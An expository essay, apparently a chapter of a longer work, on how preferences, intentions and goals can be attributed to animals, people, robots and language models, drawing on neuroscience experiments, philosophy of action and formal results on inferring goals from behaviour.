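Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for such states in monkeys in 2006. They let a monkey choose between two juices, varying the amounts from trial to trial, and recorded from single neurons in its orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. They worked out the relative value of the juices from the amounts between which the monkey was indifferent. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives an example in which one unit of grape juice was worth three of apple.

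Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe the three types of cell found in the experiment. Some cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer. Others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and so fired at the same rate for six units of apple as for two of grape. A third type responded only to which juice the monkey chose. The cells' firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it, so it seemed to be related to juices rather than movements.

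Padoa-Schioppa and Assad then added a third juice and offered the three in pairs. Cells that tracked the value of one juice did so in the same way whatever the alternative was. If a monkey's choices follow from values that don't change with the alternative, and it chooses A over B and B over C, then it must value A more than C and won't choose C over A. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex seems to make such cycles more likely. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that people with this damage made intransitive choices between foods more often than healthy people did, although their injuries were usually large.

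A cell's firing could follow the monkey's preferences without influencing them, so experimenters have also stimulated the cells with electric current. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), a weak current raised the value of individual offers, which biased the monkeys' choices predictably, while a stronger current made their choices erratic. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used still weaker currents and showed the monkeys one offer after the other. Current during the first offer did not affect how consistently the monkeys chose, but during the second, when they could begin to compare, it made their choices more variable without changing the relative value of the juices.

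One later experiment closely resembles the traveller's lottery. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, had two monkeys choose between options that varied in the amount of juice and the chance of getting it. For each set of options, they found the probability at which a monkey was indifferent and the probability at which a neuron in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, responded equally to both options. Of 28 neurons that responded to both amount and probability, 16 had indifference points that rose and fell with the monkey's own. On average, the neurons' and monkeys' indifference points differed by less than 0.01, but the standard deviation was 0.29, so a single neuron's indifference point was often far from the monkey's.

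In both regions, some cells fire *less* as value rises, so a high firing rate isn't by itself a sign of liking.

### One scale or many comparisons?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that brains routinely put options on a single scale of value. Experimenters measure value by choice, so anything that influences choice, such as attention, will correlate with value. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which to their knowledge nobody had tried. If a neuron encodes value, two pictures that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce the same response as one picture that promises 0.2 millilitres.

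They also point out that an animal can learn to choose well without learning what anything is worth. Suppose four actions earn one, two, three and three drops of juice. Some learning methods only strengthen whichever action turns out better than expected, and an animal that learns this way may end up always choosing the third action. Nobody could tell from its tendencies that two drops are better than one. People sometimes choose as if they had learned this way. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and his colleagues, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of another two brought punishments less often. Later they tended to choose the better of the punishing options over the worse of the rewarding ones, even though the rewarding one was worth more.

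More recent recordings also count against a single scale. In Perkins and Rich (2025), *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, coloured bars showed two monkeys how sweet each drink was and how likely they were to get it. Only about 10 per cent of the 322 orbitofrontal neurons encoded sweetness and probability together at any moment, as a signal of overall value should. Between 20 and 30 per cent encoded just one of them. The monkeys also made more mistakes when the bars for the same attribute used opposite codes, with a tall bar meaning "sweet" for one drink and "not sweet" for the other. Using opposite codes for the two attributes of a single drink did not increase mistakes. So the monkeys were probably comparing sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, at least some of the time.

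The ordering proposal doesn't require a single scale. The monkey has to compare outcomes it models and act on the result, but it can compare them one attribute at a time. A monkey with only a learned tendency to pick a certain picture wouldn't meet this requirement, because it would be like the rat that only stores values for levers. The evidence that monkeys model outcomes is better than the evidence that they use a single scale. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that as monkeys tired of a drink, both their choices and their neurons' responses shifted away from it.

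### Cycles and gaps

Comparing options one attribute at a time does not always produce an ordering. Suppose the traveller's brother chooses whichever of two holidays is better on more attributes.

| | Warmth | Price | Things to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | best | worst | middle |
| Hills | middle | best | worst |
| City | worst | middle | best |

He picks the beach over the hills, the hills over the city, and the city over the beach. No set of utilities can represent these preferences, because each place would need a higher utility than itself. If he has booked the hills and will pay 10 euros for each swap to a place he prefers, he will move to the beach, then the city, then back to the hills, having spent 30 euros to end up with his original booking.

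Yet if somebody offers him only the beach or the hills, and he books the beach because it is warmer and has more to do, he is surely aiming at a beach holiday. So an aim requires only a comparison among the options the agent is considering, not a transitive ranking of everything. When all three destinations are available, his rule doesn't determine a choice, and until something else settles the matter, he doesn't seem to be aiming at any particular one.

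Preferences can also have gaps. The traveller may be unable to say whether she would rather have a week in the hills or a week with her grandmother, even when the hotel in the hills adds a free breakfast. If she found the two weeks equally good, the breakfast ought to decide it. So she neither prefers one nor is indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete. Theorists can represent her with several utility functions at once, and say that she prefers one thing to another only when every function ranks it higher. One function might give the hills 0.6 and her grandmother 0.4, and another might give them 0.6 and 0.8. Breakfast raises the hills to 0.61 in both, which doesn't change either ranking. Both functions put the city at 0, so she still prefers either week to the city.

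Choices tend to hide these gaps. She has only one week off, so she will go somewhere, and an observer who defines preference by choice will record that she preferred the place she chose.

### Settling on a road

The traveller can drive home by the river road or the motorway, and she ranks them exactly equal. On Friday she settles on the river road for Sunday and writes to a friend who lives along it to arrange lunch. She stops checking the motorway traffic reports. Her ranking of the roads didn't change when she settled, so settling can't consist in ranking the river road higher.

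The river road does become better once her friend is expecting her, but she arranged the lunch because she had already settled on that road. Even if she was choosing between whole trips all along, lunch included, the two could still be equally good, since she might have another friend beside the motorway whom she likes just as much.

Cases like this led the philosopher Michael Bratman to argue, in a 1987 book, that intentions are distinct states, not combinations of beliefs and desires. An intention normally stays in place unless something prompts the agent to reconsider. It gives her further problems to solve, such as where to stop for petrol, and it rules out options that conflict with it. Intentions must also be consistent with each other in a way that desires need not be. The traveller can want to spend all of August at the beach and also want to spend all of it in the hills, but it would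 be irrational for her to intend both.

Bratman also used an imaginary video game to separate intending from aiming. An ambidextrous man plays two games at once, trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. It makes sense for him to aim at both, because that improves his chance of hitting one. But he can't sensibly intend to hit both, and he has no reason to intend to hit one rather than the other. If Bratman is right, a person can aim at something without intending it, so the ordering proposal could be a good theory of aims and still not cover intentions.

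### Building an intention from simpler parts

Intention is hard to define as wanting to do something and believing that you will, because a person can have the intention without the belief, or the desire and the belief without the intention. The definition would explain how the traveller can want to take either road but intend, after Friday, to take the river road, since she now believes that she will take it. But in Bratman's example, a man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home without believing that he will, because he knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to ride straight home without thinking. The traveller, in turn, may be sure that she will absent-mindedly take the motorway, as she usually does, while intending not to.

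Michael Ridge suggested explaining intentions by desires alone. Roughly, somebody intends to do a thing if she wants to do it, wants nothing incompatible more, and wants to stop deliberating about it. This explains why intentions resist reconsideration. But suppose that on Friday night the traveller is tired of deliberating and goes to bed without choosing a road. She wants to take the river road and wants no alternative more, the same is true of the motorway, and she wants to stop deliberating about both. On this account she intends to take both roads, even though she hasn't settled on either.

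What she lacks on Friday night is something that singles out one road. A third approach supplies it with a stored plan. When her ranking ends in a tie, some process in her brain picks a road, perhaps at random, and records it. The record then does four things:

1. It stays in place unless she learns something important enough to reopen the question.
2. It starts her looking for the means to carry it out.
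3. It excludes options that conflict with it.
4. It sets off the drive on Sunday.

A physical system can do all of this. In 1988 Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack described a design for a program that works in roughly this way.

The stored plan also predicts behaviour that the ranking doesn't. Suppose each road takes three hours, and on Saturday she hears that the motorway will be a minute quicker. If only her current ranking mattered, she would switch. If she has already planned to take the river road, she probably won't switch to save a minute, though she might to save an hour. A defender of the ranking can add a small penalty for changing one's mind, which explains why she stays with the river road but not why she starts thinking about petrol stations along it.

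This seems the best of the three accounts, though it adds to the ordering proposal rather than following from it. It also has to explain why conflicting intentions are a *fault*. A naturalist can say that natural selection or learning has given plans the function of coordinating what a person does over time, and that two plans that can't both succeed fail at this. On this view, the fault is of the same kind as a kidney's failure to filter blood, but some philosophers mean more than this when they call a person irrational.

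### The climber's hand

In 1973 Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens, and the other man falls. The climber got what he wanted because he wanted it, but he didn't drop the man intentionally.

The case is a problem for the ordering proposal. The climber models both outcomes, ranks letting go above holding on, and lets go because of that ranking. The shopper driven past the bakery by a fire alarm was an easier case, because her ranking didn't help cause her walk. Adding a stored plan doesn't solve the problem. The climber might decide to let go in one minute, and be so horrified by his decision that his hand slips at once.

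Evidently the ranking has to cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anybody could say what that way was. Some philosophers have required the intention to cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. But every movement has many steps between brain and hand, and we would need a reason for objecting to an attack of nerves as one of them.

A better suggestion is that a movement is intentional only if the plan keeps guiding it. If the climber had let go on purpose, he could have done it slowly, or with one hand, and he could have stopped if the other man had found a foothold. But his trembling hand would have slipped in the same way whatever he had planned. A plan that guides the movement corrects it when it departs from what he planned, much as the torpedo corrects its heading. Unlike the torpedo's error signal, though, the climber's plan represents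 a movement he hasn't yet made.

The same idea helps with accidents that happen later in the causal chain. Davidson discussed a man who shoots at somebody and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman controlled his trigger finger, but what happened after that didn't match his plan, and he couldn't correct it.

Christopher Peacocke thought of a harder case, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and moves his limbs to match. The movements follow the man's plan in every detail, but many people feel that they are the neurophysiologist's actions and not his. If a machine relayed the signals instead, as one might for someone with a damaged spine, most of us would say that the man was moving his own arm. The important difference seems to be that the neurophysiologist could decide not to carry out his intentions.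 A naturalist can exclude her by requiring that no link in the chain depend on another system's rankings and plans. This condition doesn't leave "decide" unexplained, and it is no harder to state in physical terms than the climber's own ranking and plan.

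## One behaviour, many possible goals: the robot in a corridor

If a man's own ranking and plan guide his arm, the movement is his, but an observer usually sees only the movement. Suppose a small robot rolls down a corridor to a T-junction and always turns right. At least three explanations fit:

1. It wants to be on the right, and plans well.
2. It wants to be on the left, and plans perfectly badly, so it always picks the worst way to get what it wants.
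3. It wants nothing and follows a rule.

Watching more runs won't help, because all three explanations predict a right turn every time. The second explanation sounds silly for a robot, but people explain each other's behaviour in similar ways. A woman who is late for every appointment may not care about being on time, or she may care a great deal but be bad at judging how long journeys take.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

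Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the problem precise. They describe an agent by a *reward function* $R$, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if

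$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The three explanations of the robot are three such pairs.

| Explanation | Reward for right | Reward for left | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants right, plans well | 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward |
| Wants left, plans badly | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | turns right whatever the rewards are |

Any reward function fits any policy, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that policy. More data can't remove this ambiguity, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result showing that if a helper can't infer someone's wishes, then whatever it does, the person might have wishes for which it falls short by at least half the largest possible amount.

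The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits lets us compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Once we have the policy, a few more lines of program give us each of the three pairs in the table.
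3. So all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

The true explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it has to include the size of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of what those people wanted would have to allow for that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer but don't prove it, and they admit that their whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true explanation is a single character.

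Simplicity helps even less in telling a wish from its opposite, because a programmer needs only two minus signs to turn "wants $R$ and plans by $p$" into "wants the reverse and plans in reverse". Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about what others want must share assumptions that observation can't supply. One such assumption is the principle of charity that David Lewis proposed to use in interpreting Karl.

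This would be a serious problem for a naturalist if behaviour were the only physical evidence. But a planner also determines what the robot would do with *different* rewards, and the explanations predict different behaviour there. Suppose an engineer opens the robot, finds a 1 stored for right and a 0 for left, and swaps them, much as an experimenter might put a rat off its pellets. If the robot wanted to be on the right and planned well, it should now turn left, but if it was following a rule, it should still turn right.

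The explanation that the robot is a bad planner still fits after the swap, because we can read the stored numbers with a minus sign in front and get the same prediction. But if the two explanations give the same prediction for every change anyone could make, inside the robot or outside it, they seem to differ only in notation. With the woman who is always late, the predictions differ, because a reliable estimate of the journey time should make her leave earlier only if she cares about being on time.

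### A world in which it does everything right

McGregor and colleagues assume instead that the system acts perfectly, and let the observer invent the world it takes itself to be in. Their framework has three parts:

1. The system's policy says how likely it is to take each action after any series of sensor readings.
2. An imagined environment receives those actions and returns sensor readings. It also produces a success signal, which the system can't see.
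3. An observer may attribute the beliefs and the goal that this environment represents if the policy is optimal there, meaning that no other policy has a better chance of success at least once.

The robot's behaviour is optimal for reaching a charger in a world with one on the right, and also for avoiding a pit in a world with one on the left. The real corridor need not contain a charger or a pit.

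The main result of *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) about such attributions is that a policy is *uniquely* optimal in some imagined environment if and only if it is deterministic, that is, involves no chance.

If the robot tosses a coin at the junction, its policy can't be the only optimal one. Its probability of success is the average of what it would get by always turning right and by always turning left. An average can't be higher than both numbers, so at least one of those simpler policies does at least as well as the coin. A deterministic system's policy, however, is the only optimal one in a world where any departure from it makes success impossible. For a robot that always turns right, this is a world in which a single left turn is fatal.

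Optimality is therefore a poor test of agency. A clockwork toy and a stone both pass it, because an observer can score whatever they do as perfect. A hare that dodges at random to confuse a dog fails it, although the hare is surely trying to escape. The test is weaker still if a policy only has to be optimal, rather than uniquely optimal, because every policy is optimal when success is impossible. McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as a kind of "no-go theorem" and acknowledge that their framework can't determine which attributions are better than others.

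They suspect the answer lies in the limits of real agents. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he drives past both. If he exits with probability $q$ each time, he succeeds with probability $q(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=\tfrac12$, where it equals $\tfrac14$. Among policies that don't use memory, a random one is now uniquely best. So if we know what a system *can't* do, some random behaviour can look like good planning.

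The framework also makes it hard to separate what a system believes from what it wants. Suppose the robot needs to succeed only once, and its first move has a 0.9 chance of success. The robot can't tell whether that move succeeded. If it did, turning right would bring a second success, but if it failed, only turning left would bring success. The robot should turn left, since it doesn't need a second success. An observer who knew only its policy might well conclude that the robot is sure its first move failed.

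### Beliefs that have to keep up

One way to restrict these stories is to look at what happens inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require the observer to assign each internal state a belief, which is a set of probabilities for hidden facts about an imagined world. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world. When a sensor reading arrives, the belief assigned to the new internal state must be the one Bayes' rule gives, and the system's output must be the best action given that belief.

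Suppose we say the robot believes that its charger is equally likely to be on either side, and that a lamp on the charger's side flashes 80 per cent of the time, with the other lamp flashing otherwise. After one flash on the right, the probability that the charger is on the right should be 0.8, and after two it should be

$$\frac{0.8\times0.8}{0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2}\approx0.94.$$

If the second flash leaves the robot in exactly the state it was in after the first, we have to give up this interpretation.

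Biehl and Virgo's condition is real progress, because it stops us from attributing any belief we like at any moment. But the robot that always turns right still satisfies it. We can imagine a world with only one possible state, where turning right is always the best action. The robot has nothing to learn there, so its belief never needs to change. The condition therefore excludes many elaborate interpretations of simple machines, but not trivial ones like this.

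### Does the goal help us predict?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so lets us predict it well with less work. In his *intentional stance*, we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, whereas in the *physical stance* we predict it from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. We learn nothing more about the robot from "it wants to be on the right" than from "it turns right", so talking about its goal doesn't improve our predictions.

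*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so we might as well use Newton's laws from the start. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A program that plays the board game Go is simpler to describe by its goal, because "it wants to win" is very short, while a description of its workings would include a huge list of numbers.

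Orseau and colleagues then tried to turn this comparison into a measurement. They moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four balloons, and compared two families of explanation. A *device*'s next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons by the best route, apart from occasional mistakes. They calculated how probable the observed moves were under each family, then used Bayes' rule, starting from even odds, to get the probability that the triangle is an agent.

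The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

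For the straight run, the difference of 6.9 means odds of nearly a thousand to one in favour of an agent. The roundabout route also counts as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule would have led to it.

The results match what most people would say, but they depend on which explanations the researchers included. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. Treating it as an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the 64.5 for treating it as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the triangle was classified as an agent. If the list of goals had included "go round in circles", the agent explanation would presumably have scored much better for the circling triangle too.

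Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective. McGregor and colleagues go further, questioning whether we can distinguish agents from non-agents by behaviour in this way, since any deterministic behaviour is the best possible for *some* goal. Dennett can fairly answer that a goal that simply lists everything a system does is as long as the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so it doesn't give us a shorter description.

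His standard is good for choosing between attributions, but an attribution can predict behaviour well without identifying its cause, as with the *Portia* spider's supposed plan.

### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent until somebody chooses a frame of reference. They start from a common definition with four conditions, and claim that each depends on a choice:

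- An agent has a boundary. When a person feels her way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
- It is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model identifies such a source depends on which variables the modeller includes.
- It has a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20.
- It adapts. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

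Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. Their examples do show that researchers should state these choices. But speed also depends on a frame of reference, and once we choose the platform as the frame, the train's speed doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Some frames are also better than others. A frame in which the stuck thermostat counts as goal-directed doesn't help us repair it, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a way to choose between frames.

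Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One measure they criticise, by Matt MacDermott and his colleagues, treats a mouse as directed toward cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to get cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that in a maze with no cheese, searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. The mouse might also want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If there are two mice and one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To find out, we have to model what each mouse expects of the other, which quickly becomes too hard to compute.

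They also doubt that we can identify a system's goal by looking inside it, because different systems may pursue the same goal by different mechanisms. A mouse may also represent only "something yellow" when we would describe its goal as cheese.

To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence that the weights held no information about the task. The networks had learned their tasks, so running them on examples from both tasks could presumably have shown which one many of them had learned. The experiment shows that one way of reading the weights failed. It is also doubtful that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal.

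The problem of which cheese the mouse wants is more serious, but experiments can reduce it. We can swap the cheese for another piece, feed the mouse beforehand, or make it dislike cheese in particular. No set of experiments will rule out every alternative, so we may end up with a range of possible goals. The result can still be objective, just as a kitchen scale measures weight objectively but only to within a range.

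### Rewiring the corridor

We can also tell apart the explanations of the robot's behaviour by varying the tests. If we move the charger to the left and the robot goes left, it isn't following the rule "turn right". If we cross the wires to its wheels and it still reaches the charger after a few attempts, it isn't following a fixed rule for turning its wheels either.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) applies a test like this to a thermostat. If somebody connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it turns the air conditioner up whenever the room gets colder, which makes the room colder still. A system that kept succeeding through many such changes would need some way to track the effects of its actions.

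In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that is given goals from outside, such as reaching one state and then another, and does reasonably well at a wide range of them. They prove that an observer who knows the goals can work out from the agent's choices how likely each of its actions is to lead from one state to another.

Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that an attempt to turn right works only 70 per cent of the time. The robot has learned this figure, but we don't know it. We ask the robot to attempt the turn ten times, and to commit beforehand to one of two results, either more than $r$ successful turns or at most $r$. When $r$ is 6, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance, so a competent robot chooses that. When $r$ is 7, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, so it switches. From this switch, we can work out that an attempted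 turn succeeds between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time.

Goals with more stages give better estimates. If the agent achieves every goal of up to $n$ stages at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $P$ is the true probability. For the slipping wheels, an agent that does only half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 stages still fixes the figure to within about 0.09.

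Agents that care only about the next step don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all next-step goals while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, their method also worked on agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state of the world, and to less general agents.

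This is a good answer to the idea that everything about an agent depends on who is observing it, because we can check the recovered figure against the actual wheels. But the figure doesn't show what the robot wants. Richens and colleagues assume the goal is known and work out the model, while other methods assume the model and work out the goal. Levine points out that we can't work out both from behaviour alone, which was also Lewis's difficulty with Karl.

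The theorem is also about what a policy contains, not how the agent produces it. A table listing the right action for every goal and every history would contain the model in this sense, but it wouldn't satisfy the ordering proposal, because it never compares one future with another.

To find out whether an agent compares futures, we have to look inside it. Researchers have trained programs to read the position on a game board from a neural network's internal activity, then altered that activity and checked whether the network chose moves as if the position had changed. Richens and colleagues caution that with a trained program, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the program. Altering the activity gives better evidence because it shows whether the network uses what the program reads.

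In the corridor robot, we would look for a part that represents each room and a part that ranks the rooms, then change one without changing the other. If we reversed the ranking and the robot took a sensible route to the other room, it would be hard to claim that its goal existed only in our description. If we found only a wire holding the wheels to the right, we could stop describing the robot as wanting anything.

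### Asking a language model

Researchers can ask a language model directly which outcomes it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders to allow for any tendency to choose the first option. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the holiday choices of the traveller's brother, compared with the quarter expected from random answers.

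Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. The answers clearly aren't random, but a model that had learned to answer as one consistent person would also show few cycles in its preferences. Forcing a choice also hides any gaps in those preferences. Rajcic and Søgaard's later criticism also applies here. They argue that such measurements show how well a framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

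That criticism is less convincing if the same ranking holds up when researchers change the method. They could reword the outcomes, let the model decline to choose, or give it a task in which it can bring about either outcome without being asked which it prefers. If its answers favoured the parrot but it didn't act to get one when it easily could, we would have learned more about how it answers questions than about its preferences.
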